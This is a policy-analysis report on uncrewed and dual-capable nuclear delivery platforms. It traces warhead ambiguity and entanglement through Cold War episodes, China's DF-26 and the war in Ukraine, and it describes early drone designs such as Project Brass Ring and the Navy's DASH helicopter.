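# Uncrewed Platforms That Can Carry Nuclear or Conventional Weapons

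## What warhead ambiguity is and what removing the crew changes

Many of the aircraft, missiles and ships that carry nuclear weapons are dual-capable, meaning they can carry either a nuclear or a conventional (non-nuclear) weapon. The same bomber may drop either kind of bomb, and the same type of missile may fly with either kind of warhead. *Is It a Nuke?* (Acton, 2020), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that every aircraft to which China, Russia and the United States gave a nuclear mission also had a conventional one. An opponent who watches such an aircraft take off usually cannot see what is in the bomb bay. Warhead ambiguity is an observer's inability to tell whether a weapon or platform is nuclear-armed.

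Almost all the aircraft, ships and submarines that release nuclear weapons have had people aboard. An uncrewed platform has nobody aboard, whether a remote operator or onboard automation controls it. An optionally crewed platform can operate with or without people aboard. Militaries have built a few uncrewed systems that can carry nuclear weapons and plan to build others. Analysts have imagined still more, and claims about these should not be taken as facts about deployed systems.

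In this report, "dual-capable" means physically able to carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Acton prefers the term "dual-use" because many systems could carry a nuclear warhead, but militaries assign only some of them both missions. Ambiguity can also arise when separate nuclear and conventional missiles look alike from outside.

### Three forms of entanglement

Warhead ambiguity is part of a wider problem called entanglement, the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces so that acts involving one can affect or be mistaken for acts involving the other. The American political scientist John Steinbruner seems to have been the first to use the word this way, in 2000, as Acton recounts in *Why Is Nuclear Entanglement So Dangerous?* (2019). Steinbruner had noticed that some of the early-warning radars that Russia's nuclear deterrent relied on would be close to any fighting in Central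 Europe, so non-nuclear weapons could hit them even in a small war.

Bahney and Péczeli's *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making*, a paper written to support a study for US Strategic Command, sets out the three forms usually described in the literature. One is the shared delivery system, a missile or aircraft that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

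Nuclear and conventional forces can also share a location. Russia keeps strategic submarines and bombers at the same bases as general-purpose ships and aircraft, so a strike on the conventional force could destroy part of the nuclear one. Forces can also end up close together by accident when they move. China's mobile missiles may drive far from their garrisons and end up near the launchers of other brigades, as The China Story's *China’s Missile Forces* points out.

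The remaining form is command and warning systems that serve both nuclear and non-nuclear operations. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear missiles, and can trigger missile defenses. Acton imagines a conventional war in which those defenses work well against Russian non-nuclear missiles. In this scenario, Russia attacks the satellites to weaken the defenses. The United States, now less able to detect an incoming nuclear strike, mistakes the attack for the start of one.

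Bahney and Péczeli regard this last form as the main source of danger, well ahead of dual-capable weapons. Kroenig and Massa, in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, doubt that dual-capable weapons are destabilizing at all. Wirtz and Larsen (2026), in *Back to the Future*, observe that American planners who favor mixing nuclear and conventional forces call it "conventional-nuclear integration", while those who worry about it call the same circumstances "entanglement".

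The cases below concern shared delivery systems. The other forms are mostly left aside, but command systems are indirectly relevant because a bomber flown from the ground depends on radio links in a way that a bomber with a pilot aboard does not.

### Before and after launch

Acton's main contribution in *Is It a Nuke?* is to distinguish pre-launch warhead ambiguity, which exists before a weapon is sent toward its target, from post-launch ambiguity, which exists between that moment and detonation. The distinction depends on the definition of launch, which for Acton is the moment when a delivery system starts moving toward its target after someone has decided to use the weapon. A mobile missile therefore launches when it leaves its launcher, not when the truck carrying it drives out of the garrison. An aircraft launches at takeoff if the decision to attack came first, and otherwise in the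 air, when the decision comes. Acton allows in a footnote that a cruise missile able to loiter might also launch only some time after leaving its launcher.

Under this definition, a drone on patrol could circle for days in the pre-launch phase, and its launch would consist of an order that no outside observer sees. The same is true of a crewed bomber on airborne alert, though for a shorter time. Official American usage differs. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) applies "launching" to a missile's flight away from its launch site and "releasing" to the separation of a bomb or missile from an aircraft. By those terms, a bomber already on its way to a target has neither launched nor released anything. This section uses Acton's definition because it suits a discussion of what opponents believe.

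Observers can mistake a conventional weapon for a nuclear one (a false positive) or a nuclear weapon for a conventional one (a false negative). They may also remain unsure, which Acton considers less dangerous than a firm mistake. But leaders who lack clear evidence tend to assume the worst, so they may conclude that a conventional weapon is nuclear even when their intelligence analysts are unsure.

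Most of the older debate dealt with the false positive after launch, in which a state mistakes an incoming conventional missile for a nuclear one and fires back before it lands. Optimists argue that a state such as Russia would have no rational reason to answer a small attack at once, because its nuclear forces would survive it. Pessimists reply that Russia might mistake the small attack for the start of a large one, and that even a slight chance of nuclear war is too much. The debate has made little progress, partly because post-launch ambiguity has remained almost entirely theoretical, whereas states have misjudged weapons before launch many times.

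Acton thinks the pre-launch danger is probably the greater, and gives three reasons.

The first difference is how much time leaders have to respond. Once a missile is in flight, the target's leaders have minutes to choose, in effect, between waiting and launching a nuclear response. A bomber at a forward base or a missile launcher in a forest may stay in view for days or weeks. Leaders then have many milder options, such as raising an alert or moving forces, and they are more likely to act because these options are milder.

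The second concerns false negatives. If a state mistakes an incoming nuclear missile for a conventional one, the mistake hardly matters, because the explosion will determine what happens next. But mistaking nuclear weapons for conventional ones before launch can matter a great deal. A government that deploys nuclear-armed aircraft as a warning and gets no reaction may conclude that its opponent has ignored the warning, and do something more drastic. A state may also destroy nuclear missiles that it believed were conventional, leaving its opponent afraid of losing the rest of its arsenal.

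The third is the number of countries involved. As of 2020, only Russia and the United States had the equipment and procedures to order a nuclear counterstrike before incoming warheads exploded, though China appeared to be working toward the same capability. Detecting an aircraft before launch is much easier. North Korea's air-defense radars can detect American dual-capable aircraft near its borders, and every nuclear-armed state has surveillance at least that good, so the pre-launch problem could also arise in other crises, such as one between India and Pakistan.

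Of these, the point about time bears most directly on uncrewed platforms, because a platform with no crew to tire can stay out longer. It is also the least one-sided, because a long period of ambiguity gives governments more chances to overreact but also more chances to explain themselves. Acton recommends that they give verbal assurances about conventionally armed deployments. Nobody can quantify the balance between these effects, and Acton concedes that estimating the likelihood of escalation may be impossible.

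### Platforms, vehicles and kinds of autonomy

Before launch, an observer often sees the weapon's carrier but not the weapon itself. An air-launched cruise missile is hard to observe until it flies, while the bomber carrying it may be in plain view. If one ship carries both nuclear and conventional weapons, Acton expects the ambiguity to be acute and probably impossible to resolve.

A launch platform is the aircraft, ship, submarine or vehicle that releases a weapon and can usually return. A delivery vehicle is the bomb, missile or torpedo that carries the warhead to the target and does not return. Separating the two clears up a common confusion about what would be new in an uncrewed nuclear force. The distinction comes from *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), a study of automation and nuclear stability.

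Missiles have no crews and have long been automated. People choose an intercontinental ballistic missile's target and order its launch. Once the missile leaves its silo, onboard systems guide it to the target using inertial sensors and, in some cases, star sightings.

An uncrewed platform that can patrol and return reverses that order. It leaves base with the weapon while the decision to use it is still open, perhaps for days, and should usually return with the weapon unused. Horowitz and colleagues see this as a fundamental difference from missiles, and argue that a government sending such a platform on patrol would in effect have delegated the decision to start a nuclear war to a mixture of communications links and onboard automation. That seems too strong for at least some designs. If the weapon cannot arm without a code from a human commander, people still make the decision. The government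 has instead handed over physical custody of the weapon, and depends on a radio link and software to call it back.

Uncrewed does not mean autonomous. A person at a ground station may control an aircraft with nobody in it from takeoff to landing, and that is remote control. Autonomous means able to carry out a given task without human input for some time, so the word is of little use until someone names the task. For nuclear platforms three tasks matter:

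- Navigation: following a route, holding a position, or returning to base when communications fail.
- Target choice: selecting what to strike, as opposed to flying to a target that people selected.
- Weapon release: letting go of the bomb, missile or torpedo without a human order for that act.

A ballistic missile navigates autonomously but does not choose its target or decide when to launch. A patrol drone could fly itself for days while its operators chose the target and decided whether to release the weapon. Autonomy in target choice would bring a different danger. Horowitz and colleagues note that a weapon people launched on purpose might then hit the wrong target, or even a third country. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, would always make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026). That political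 commitment does not settle whether a machine may carry the weapon before the decision is made.

None of this requires recent AI. Autopilots and similar automation have run on handwritten if-then rules for decades, and most of what Horowitz and colleagues call autonomous works that way. They also distinguish supervised autonomy, in which a person watches the system perform its task, from full autonomy, in which nobody watches for a period. Supervision is a limited safeguard. Early in the 2003 Iraq War, operators of American Patriot air-defense batteries had the final say over firing but still shot down two friendly aircraft because they trusted their automated radars.

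### Nuclear surety and unintended escalation

Nuclear surety covers the measures that keep nuclear weapons safe, secure and under authorized control. In the United States it has a precise official content. The Department of Defense sets four standards, which call for measures to prevent:

- a nuclear explosion from a weapon in an accident, or from one that a crew has jettisoned;
- deliberate arming, launching or releasing without proper authority;
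- the same acts happening inadvertently;
- unauthorized access or action, by physical or digital means, that could lead to any of them or to the loss of a weapon.

In this document, "prevent" means to make an event as unlikely as possible, without guaranteeing that it will never occur. The mention of digital means is recent. The Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, which announced the new text, acknowledged that the standards had not changed in substance since 1960.

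A crew is one of these measures. Somebody aboard can disable a faulty system or disconnect a compromised computer. Without a crew, an intruder who gains control of the platform may keep it. Cutting the radio link blocks one route of attack, but the government then can't recall the platform, and malicious software could still arrive through maintenance equipment on the ground. But people are also a risk, which is why the Pentagon continuously evaluates the reliability of everyone who works with nuclear weapons. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces to keep control among a few trusted agents. Whether removing the crew weakens surety therefore depends partly on whether a government fears outsiders more than its own officers.

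Accidental escalation results from an act that a state never meant to commit, caused by a malfunction, human error or incomplete control over its forces. An example would be a drone that loses its link and drifts over a border, prompting the neighbor to respond with force. Inadvertent escalation results from misjudgment, when a state acts deliberately but does not foresee the effect on its opponent. This would happen if a government sent a conventionally armed drone along the border on purpose and the neighbor, believing it was nuclear-armed, put its own nuclear forces on alert.

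Warhead ambiguity mostly increases the risk of inadvertent escalation, while removing the crew mostly increases the risk of accidental escalation. A platform that is both ambiguous and uncrewed combines these risks, because a neighboring state's radar shows the same track in either case.

### Four questions for every case

An observer may be able to see a platform's shape, base, escorts and movements, but may not be able to tell whether anyone is aboard. An optionally crewed aircraft, for example, may look the same with or without a crew.

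*Who can stop the weapon?* For a platform on patrol, the question is who can recall it, over what link, and what it does when the link fails. For a delivery vehicle, the question is whether anyone can stop it after launch.

*What does a platform's movement signal?* Governments move bombers and ships partly to send messages. If the warhead type is ambiguous, an opponent may miss a nuclear signal or see one that nobody intended. The opponent may also interpret the movement differently if the platform has no crew.

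Arms control has dealt with dual-capable systems by relying on distinguishing features, which are differences between the nuclear and conventional versions of a system that are visible to an inspector or satellite. The 1991 START I treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union required such features for the dual-capable systems it covered, according to an article in War on the Rocks. Autonomy is harder to inspect because it resides in software, and two aircraft with identical airframes may differ entirely in what they can do without a human order.

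## Crewed bombers and missiles: how often warheads have been misjudged

Governments have misjudged each other's weapons since the early years of the nuclear age, and in the best-documented cases people were operating the aircraft, missiles and ships involved. These cases are the baseline for assessing uncrewed platforms, because if an opponent already could not tell what a crewed bomber was carrying, removing the crew did not create that uncertainty.

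The known cases can't establish how often states misjudge warheads, because correct judgments seldom leave a record and some mistakes come to light only decades later, if at all. Acton, whose study describes the main episodes, also chose them to illustrate a danger rather than to sample the whole record.

### From Berlin in 1948 to Korea in 2017

On July 15, 1948, three weeks after the Soviet Union began its blockade of Berlin, the United States announced that it was sending B-29 bombers to Britain and Germany, officially for a training exercise. Press releases called the aircraft "atomic-capable", and the New York Times reminded readers that B-29s had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But a B-29 needed modification to carry an atomic bomb, and the ones sent to Europe had not been modified. Acton leaves open whether Soviet leaders wrongly concluded that the bombers could carry atomic bombs,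 as Washington hoped, or took the threat for a bluff.

In Cuba in 1962, nuclear weapons were mistaken for conventional ones, and conventional weapons for nuclear ones. Besides the ballistic missiles that set off the crisis, the Soviet Union shipped two kinds of coastal-defense cruise missile to the island. Both derived from the same air-launched missile and had nearly identical airframes, but the SSC-2B carried a conventional warhead and the SSC-2A a nuclear one. About eighty nuclear warheads arrived with the SSC-2As. Photographs from American U-2 spy planes showed SSC-2Bs at four sites. The SSC-2As were still in their crates, and analysts assumed that they were also SSC-2Bs. The US military therefore planned an invasion without knowing that these nuclear weapons might be used against it.

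It is hard to say how much this false negative mattered. President Kennedy and his advisers probably knew that Soviet troops had Lunas, very short-range rockets with nuclear warheads, so they would have expected some risk of a nuclear response on the beaches. But the cruise missiles could also reach American ships at sea and the naval base at Guantánamo Bay. Acton argues that a nuclear exchange would have been harder to contain once it spread beyond Cuban soil.

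American officials made the opposite mistake with some of the Soviet aircraft in Cuba, overestimating their nuclear armament. American intelligence never detected a nuclear warhead in Cuba, and had little confidence that it would detect one if it were there. But several members of ExComm, the group Kennedy set up to manage the crisis, assumed that Soviet aircraft had nuclear bombs. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara reasoned on the first day that if there were warheads for the missiles, there must be warheads for the planes. He was right about the IL-28 bombers but wrong about the MiG-21 fighters. Kennedy doubted that the MiG-21s had nuclear bombs, because he could not see why the Soviets would let a nuclear war begin in such a "half-assed way".

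The assumption affected the military advice. McNamara and Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, opposed air strikes on the missiles alone because they thought the aircraft could do similar damage to the United States. McNamara also thought that large air strikes would almost certainly lead to an invasion. The partly mistaken belief about aircraft was therefore an argument for a bigger attack, which would probably have sent American troops toward nuclear cruise missiles that nobody in Washington knew about. The two governments settled the crisis before the United States attacked.

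The false positive with the clearest military consequences came in October 1973, in the last days of the Yom Kippur War. The United States detected radiation that seemed to come from a Soviet freighter, the Mezhdurechensk, and concluded that the Soviet Union was shipping nuclear warheads to Egypt. On October 24 the United States put its nuclear forces on alert, partly to warn Moscow against sending troops to Egypt. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told reporters that other intelligence had also played a part, and Acton is almost certain that he meant intelligence about the freighter. The Soviet Union may have responded with a preliminary command to the missile units that needed the most time to prepare.

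By October 30 the CIA was no longer saying that the ship was "probably" carrying warheads, only that it might be. The type of detector involved often registered radiation that was not there. No Soviet or Russian source has confirmed the shipment since, although former Soviet officials told the Americans about the Cuban cruise missiles within months of the Soviet Union's collapse. Still, Washington might have ordered the alert because of the troops alone. The Soviet command is also uncertain, since a former Soviet official's memoir neither confirms nor contradicts it.

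In 1978 American surveillance flights photographed Soviet-built MiG-23s in Cuba but could not establish which version they were. One version, which the Soviet Union had exported widely, had only conventional missions. The other had a nuclear role, and until then only Soviet forces had flown it. The two differed in engine parts and weapon fittings that were not visible from the air. A committee that included the defense secretary and the national security adviser took up the matter, and Secretary of State Cyrus Vance raised it with the Soviet ambassador in November. The following February the magazine of Cuba's armed forces published high-quality photographs, probably on Soviet instructions, and the CIA identified the conventional version. This was a case of uncertainty more than error, but it lasted three months in peacetime and was resolved only because the other side chose to release the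 photographs.

In the most recent of these episodes, in 2017, the United States flew B-1B bombers near North Korea as a show of conventional strength. The B-1B had lost its nuclear mission in 1994, and later modifications made it unable to carry nuclear weapons. North Korea's state news agency still described one exercise as a "nuclear bomb dropping drill" and another as practice for a surprise nuclear strike. North Korea's leaders may have believed this, or they may only have found it useful to say. A mistake would have been understandable, because official American sources have occasionally implied that the B-1B is still dual-capable. Acton records only a verbal response from North Korea.

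Only some of these misjudgments happened because weapons looked alike. In Cuba, analysts assumed that the weapons still in crates were like the ones they could see, and McNamara and Taylor assumed the worst because underestimating the threat would have been the more serious mistake. In 1973 the problem was a faulty instrument. Acton expects analysts to err about equally in both directions, so leaders' tendency to assume the worst makes false positives more likely than false negatives.

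Since 1968, American policy has been to keep nuclear weapons off combat aircraft in flight except in a crisis or war, and Russia reportedly has a similar policy. This keeps misjudgments about warheads rare in peacetime, because an observer who sees a bomber can be fairly confident that it is not carrying a nuclear weapon. Routine patrols with nuclear weapons, crewed or uncrewed, would remove that confidence.

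### China's DF-26

The leading current example is China's DF-26, a truck-launched ballistic missile with a range of about 4,000 kilometers, enough to reach American bases on Guam. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 300 launchers in eight brigades, with two more brigades possibly under construction. The Pentagon counted only 18 launchers in 2018. The paper assigns perhaps 100 nuclear warheads to the force. Even if China put each warhead on a separate launcher, an observer who assumed that any given launcher was nuclear would be wrong about two times out of three.

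China is thought to keep nearly all its warheads in storage, away from the launchers, which limits confusion in peacetime. Confusion is harder to avoid if the launchers leave their garrisons in a crisis, and then it matters how China organizes its units. China appears to have long kept nuclear and conventional missiles in separate brigades, so an observer who knew where a launcher came from also knew its mission. In 2020 Acton could not yet tell whether China would divide the DF-26 in the same way or give single brigades both missions, and suggested that one mixed brigade could set a precedent for others. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the 646 Brigade at Korla now reportedly has both nuclear and conventional missions, the first confirmed case in China.

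Separate brigades would not remove the problem entirely, because launchers move. The 1991 START treaty limited each deployment area for Soviet mobile intercontinental missiles to 125,000 square kilometers, the area of a circle with a radius of about 200 kilometers. Acton uses that radius as a guide to how far launchers might travel from their garrisons. By that estimate, nuclear and conventional units could mingle if their bases were less than 400 kilometers apart. In 2020 only one pair of Chinese brigades with versions of the same missile seemed to be that close, but a leaked Chinese military textbook from 2004 envisages moving conventional missiles between theaters in wartime, which could bring many more units together.

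Analysts also disagree about whether a crew can change the warhead in the field. In *China's DF-26*, Pollack cites Chinese sources, including a 2017 television feature, that suggest every launcher and crew prepares to handle every type of warhead. He reports that Jordan Wilson instead took the missile's modular design to mean only that China can assign a launcher to either a nuclear or a conventional brigade. According to The Washington Times, the US Defense Intelligence Agency has since described a hinged payload door for loading either kind of warhead and called it unique among China's nuclear-capable systems.

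Kristensen and colleagues are more cautious, noting that a nuclear mission requires special hardware, software and personnel, which probably limits how freely a unit can switch. The Pentagon lists three variants of the missile, and in September 2025 China paraded a conventional one under the name DF-26D. If the nuclear and conventional variants differ visibly, analysts may be able to tell them apart in satellite images, as they can with some versions of the older DF-21. But if crews can swap warheads in the field, an observer who tracks a launcher from its garrison may still not know what it is carrying when it stops.

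### Spirals, reckless strikes and the reply to both

In Acton's account of a false positive, a state mistakes its opponent's conventional bombers for nuclear-armed ones and concludes that the opponent is threatening a nuclear attack or secretly preparing one. It then disperses its own nuclear forces or issues a threat. The opponent, which believed it was fighting a conventional war, sees this as an unprovoked nuclear move and responds in kind. It will also have taken few precautions, since it never expected anyone to misread its bombers. The mistake could instead make the first state more careful, but Acton thinks a spiral of escalation is more likely.

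Acton's evidence is that nuclear alerts have often prompted other nuclear alerts. Moscow probably answered the American alerts of 1960, 1962 and 1973 with alerts of its own, or at least prepared to. China put its nuclear forces on alert in 1969 after Soviet nuclear threats. None of these exchanges led to nuclear use. Most began with real nuclear activity rather than a mistake, but Acton argues that a mistaken state would react in the same way because it would not know it was mistaken.

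A false negative can make an attack look safer than it is. If the United States hit nuclear missiles by mistake in a war with China, China would still have most of its arsenal, but it could respond by fitting warheads to its remaining missiles, threatening nuclear use or, at worst, using a nuclear weapon. A false negative can also cause a state to miss a warning, although warnings can be missed for other reasons. During the Berlin crisis of 1958–59, the Soviet Union moved nuclear-armed missiles into East Germany as a signal, but President Eisenhower probably never knew they were there.

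Kroenig and Massa object that writers on entanglement rarely explain why any leader would choose to start a nuclear war. The usual explanation, "use it or lose it," is that a state that fears for its nuclear weapons will fire them before an enemy can destroy them. Kroenig and Massa call this a false dilemma because the state could also negotiate, surrender, fight on with conventional weapons, hide its missiles or send its submarines to sea. Firing first would be worse than any of these if the enemy could survive the strike and retaliate, as the United States could. In their example, Kim Jong Un watches American bombers fly past. The chance that a given flight begins a disarming attack is very small, whereas launching a nuclear weapon might well provoke the attack he feared.

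A state that detects an approaching bomber may not have time to fire first. A bomber flying at 1,000 kilometers an hour and detected 100 kilometers away arrives in six minutes. In that time the state would have to identify the aircraft, inform its leaders, reach a decision, transmit the order and launch.

The two sides are partly arguing about different events. Kroenig and Massa dispute that leaders would deliberately launch first, whereas Acton is mostly concerned with the steps before a launch. Kroenig and Massa list putting bombers on alert, moving mobile missiles and making veiled nuclear threats as sensible alternatives to a nuclear attack, but the spirals Acton describes consist of such moves. Even if leaders are as rational as Kroenig and Massa expect and refuse to fire first, both arsenals might still end up on alert. Kroenig and Massa accept that alerts and delegated launch authority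 could plausibly increase the risk of a nuclear accident, and that this may deserve more study. Their six-minute example also concerns a bomber already close to its target, not one that has been at a forward base for a week.

Ambiguity might even prevent attacks. Kroenig and Massa observe that dual-capable missiles give an enemy more targets to destroy in a disarming strike, which protects the arsenal whatever anyone believes about escalation. An enemy might also spare all the missiles for fear of hitting a nuclear one. Acton agrees that uncertainty could have this effect, since people tend to avoid gambles when they don't know the odds. But this restraint depends on the enemy taking escalation seriously, and Kroenig and Massa think it has little reason to. They therefore conclude that states relying on entanglement for deterrence are likely to have trouble making their threats credible.

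Their historical evidence is stronger. Soviet pilots fought American B-29 and B-45 bombers over Korea while Washington was making nuclear threats. Reconnaissance versions of American bombers flew into Soviet airspace, and Soviet interceptors shot some down. India used its Mirage 2000, which also has a nuclear role, against Pakistani forces in 1999 and again in the 2019 crisis. None of this led to nuclear use. The 1991 Gulf War, another of their cases, is weaker evidence. Iraq did not use chemical weapons when American dual-capable bombers attacked it, but it had no nuclear weapons.

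### The war in Ukraine

Russia's war against Ukraine has tested both arguments on a larger scale. Russia has fired many dual-capable missiles. RUSI's *The Oreshnik Ballistic Missile* lists the Iskander, Kinzhal and Kalibr, and *Russian Novel Nuclear Weapons and War-Fighting Capabilities* adds the Tsirkon. In late 2022 there were reports that Russia had removed the nuclear warheads from some missiles and fired the missiles at Ukraine. 19FortyFive's *Is Russia Removing Nuclear Warheads from Missiles to Attack Ukraine* (2022) suggests that Russia was short of conventional missiles, wanted decoys and hoped to unsettle its enemies. Russia's bombers have also carried out conventional strikes, and their Kh-101 was the war's most widely used air-launched cruise missile when The War Zone published *Takeaways From Russia’s Missile War On Ukraine*.

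No nuclear response followed, which supports those who doubt that a conventional missile in flight would set off a nuclear war. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so it could not have made the mistake pessimists worry about, which is answering a conventional missile with a nuclear one. The NATO governments that could have made it were not the target.

After hundreds of conventional strikes, observers are likely to assume that the next missile is conventional too. That makes them less likely to mistake a conventional missile for a nuclear one, but more likely to mistake a nuclear missile for a conventional one. Before the attack on Hiroshima in 1945, the United States flew small unescorted groups of B-29s on practice runs over Japan, partly, Acton notes, to get the Japanese used to them.

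In November 2024 Russia fired an Oreshnik, a dual-capable intermediate-range missile, at the city of Dnipro without a nuclear warhead. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) judged that cheaper Iskanders would have had a similar impact and that the attack was mostly attention-seeking. According to RUSI, countries generally reserve missiles of this size for nuclear roles, so firing one sends a stronger nuclear message than firing an Iskander. Russia fired a second Oreshnik in January 2026, at the Lviv region, according to Kabachynskyi's *RS-26 Rubezh, Oreshnik, or Kedr*. As with the B-29s in 1948, a government was making a nuclear threat with a weapon that was not nuclear-armed, although the Oreshnik, unlike the B-29s, could have carried a nuclear warhead.

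Despite the threat, Ukraine attacked Russia's nuclear-capable bombers about six months later. On June 1, 2025, in Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases. Ukraine reported hitting 41 aircraft. Analysts at Jane's, a defense intelligence company, confirmed that at least 22 were destroyed or heavily damaged, according to *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, puts the number of strategic bombers destroyed at about 11.

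Foreign Affairs' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* notes that Moscow had long insisted a conventional attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response. CSIS, a Washington research center, judged in *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* that Ukraine's attack met one of the conditions for nuclear use in Russia's published doctrine. In the first days, it found no public sign that Russia had changed its nuclear posture. Dhaka Tribune's *Ukraine attack on Russian bombers risks escalation* reported a warning from Keith Kellogg, President Trump's envoy for Ukraine, that the risk was going "way up". But in an Atlantic Council commentary, Massa, who co-wrote the 2021 brief, called the attack a blow to the belief that such strikes automatically lead to uncontrollable nuclear escalation.

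Acton does not hold that belief, though the attack counts heavily against it. The attack also involved neither of the mistakes that his argument depends on. Ukraine knew that the bombers were nuclear-capable when it struck them, so there was no false negative. A false positive was also unlikely, because a drone of this size could not carry a nuclear weapon.

The attack also did not threaten to disarm Russia. By CSIS's count, bombers account for only 586 of Russia's estimated 2,832 strategic warheads, and Ukraine could not have destroyed the rest. A Chinese government under American attack could not be as sure that its other nuclear forces were safe. Massa accepts that a state might well use nuclear weapons to stop an attack that was destroying a large part of its arsenal.

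Russia's earlier reactions suggest it cared more about who was behind an attack than about what the attack hit. CSIS notes that Moscow said little when Ukraine destroyed nuclear-capable bombers in 2023. Moscow warned of an "asymmetrical" response after strikes on its early-warning radars in May 2024, which it blamed partly on American support. The first Oreshnik launch followed Ukrainian strikes with Western missiles on conventional targets inside Russia. These reactions support Acton's view that states take nuclear steps short of nuclear use, but not the idea that confusion about warheads caused those steps.

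### What an absence of nuclear use can show

Kroenig and Massa argue that the burden of proof now lies with those who fear entanglement, because no dual-capable system has ever led to nuclear escalation. That record is evidence, but a short record rules out only high risks. If each of *n* similar crises had the same independent probability *p* of ending in nuclear use, the probability that none would do so is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, ten crises without nuclear use are enough to reject any risk above about 26 percent per crisis. Thirty lower that limit to just under 10 percent, and a hundred to about 3 percent. Thirty such crises therefore could not exclude a 9 percent risk of nuclear use in each one, which few people would accept.

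Real crises also differ, and a border clash is weak evidence about a war over a government's survival. Kroenig and Massa acknowledge that there has never been a large war between nuclear powers, nor a case in which dual-capable platforms could plausibly have disarmed an opponent. For these situations *n* is zero, so the calculation puts no limit on *p*. Acton likewise warns against extrapolating from so few serious crises. The missing evidence does not support his argument either, since it does not show that the risk is high.

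Fear of escalation may also have helped to prevent nuclear use. *Averting Acute Escalation in Russia's War against Ukraine* describes how Western governments had to weigh the risks of even indirect involvement, and cites a 2023 study in which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, set out plausible paths to inadvertent escalation. If governments avoided some actions because they thought them too dangerous, the absence of nuclear use does not show that those actions would have been safe.

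The evidence from Ukraine is also recent. The US government took about thirty years to learn of the nuclear cruise missiles in Cuba, and any similar mistake made since 2022 may still be secret.

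## The US Navy's drone helicopter for torpedoes and nuclear depth charges

In late 1949 the US Air Force began planning to turn its new jet bomber, the B-47, into a drone that would carry the hydrogen bomb to the Soviet Union, a plan it later named Project Brass Ring. The bomb did not exist yet, and the Atomic Energy Commission, which was designing it, told the Air Force little, so planners had to guess at its effects. Rawnsley's *America Almost Had a Nuclear-Armed Drone Bomber ... in the 1950s* quotes a declassified Air Force history that says they expected "an inferno capable of charring wood at 20 miles". They doubted that a crew could drop such a bomb and survive.

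Planners assumed a 10,000-pound bomb, a flight of 4,000 nautical miles and a deadline of two and a half years, which ruled out every missile the Air Force was developing. In *Post-World War II Bombers, 1945-1973*, Knaack (1988) writes that a crew would have flown the drone from takeoff through its last aerial refueling, then bailed out over friendly territory. The uncrewed bomber would have flown on, guided by an automatic navigator and a star tracker, and then either dived into the target or released the bomb and destroyed itself.

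The automatic navigator was the hard part, and by 1952 neither of the companies working on one could meet the deadline, which had already slipped to July 1954. The Air Force turned instead to having a second, crewed B-47 steer the drone by radio all the way. Test flights began in May 1952 and went well, but an enemy could jam the radio. A bomber that navigated entirely by itself would have avoided jamming, but presumably it could not have been recalled.

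The Air Force canceled Brass Ring on April 1, 1953, because bomber crews could survive dropping the hydrogen bomb themselves. Tests showed that a B-36 could drop the bomb by parachute about as accurately as an ordinary bomb, and the slower fall gave the crew time to get away. Nuclear tests in late 1952 convinced scientists that the plane would be far enough away to be safe. The project's estimated cost had also doubled to $10.3 million, and new overseas bases had made long range less important. One colonel called Brass Ring an "operationally unfeasible, undependable and unproven" way to deliver the bomb.

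These drones had bomber airframes, but none would have returned, so each would have been a delivery vehicle, like a missile. The Navy's drone helicopter, which entered service a decade later, was a launch platform because it released its weapon and flew home.

### Old destroyers and longer-range sonar

The Navy developed the Drone Anti-Submarine Helicopter (DASH), designated the QH-50, because its destroyers could detect submarines farther away than they could effectively attack them. By the mid-1950s a destroyer's sonar could detect a submarine almost 10,000 yards away, far beyond the reach of its depth-charge launchers. Naval Gazing's *DASH* (2026) calculates that even a fast torpedo would have taken seven and a half minutes to cover that distance. In that time, a submarine making 20 knots would have moved two and a half nautical miles.

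The Navy was also developing ASROC, a rocket that could carry a torpedo or a nuclear depth charge. But ASROC was expensive and unguided, and the new AN/SQS-26 sonar was expected to detect submarines beyond ASROC's range. A drone helicopter could go farther, and its controllers could correct its course in flight.

Most of the ships that needed such a weapon were Second World War destroyers, which the Navy was rebuilding because it could not afford to replace them all. They were too small for full-size helicopters, and naval aviators disliked flying from small decks in rough seas. In April 1958 the Navy hired Gyrodyne, a small company on Long Island, to turn its one-man helicopter, the Rotorcycle, into a drone. Removing the pilot allowed it to carry a heavier weapons load. The Navy also hoped the drone could fly in weather too bad for a crewed helicopter. The reasons for removing the crew,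 unlike those for Brass Ring, had little to do with nuclear weapons.

### From the flight deck to the target

The Gyrodyne Helicopter Historical Foundation's *The DASH Weapon System* describes how two officers flew each mission from the ship. The first stood beside the flight deck. Once the engine was running, he applied full power, released the cable holding the drone down, and sent it off at a chosen altitude and heading. The second sat in the combat information center, where the crew combined radar and sonar data. He followed the drone on radar and took over control by radio. His screen also showed the submarine's position from sonar, and when the two positions coincided, he used switches to arm and release the weapon. He then flew the drone back toward the ship, where the deck officer landed it.

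DASH was therefore remotely controlled, with little autonomy. Onboard equipment held its altitude and heading, but the drone had no sensors for finding submarines, and people chose the target and the moment of release. Its usual weapon, the Mk 44 torpedo, was more autonomous than the drone. According to the foundation's *MK-44 Torpedo*, the torpedo searched in a spiral after entering the water, homed in on whatever it detected, and carried a warhead with 75 pounds of high explosive.

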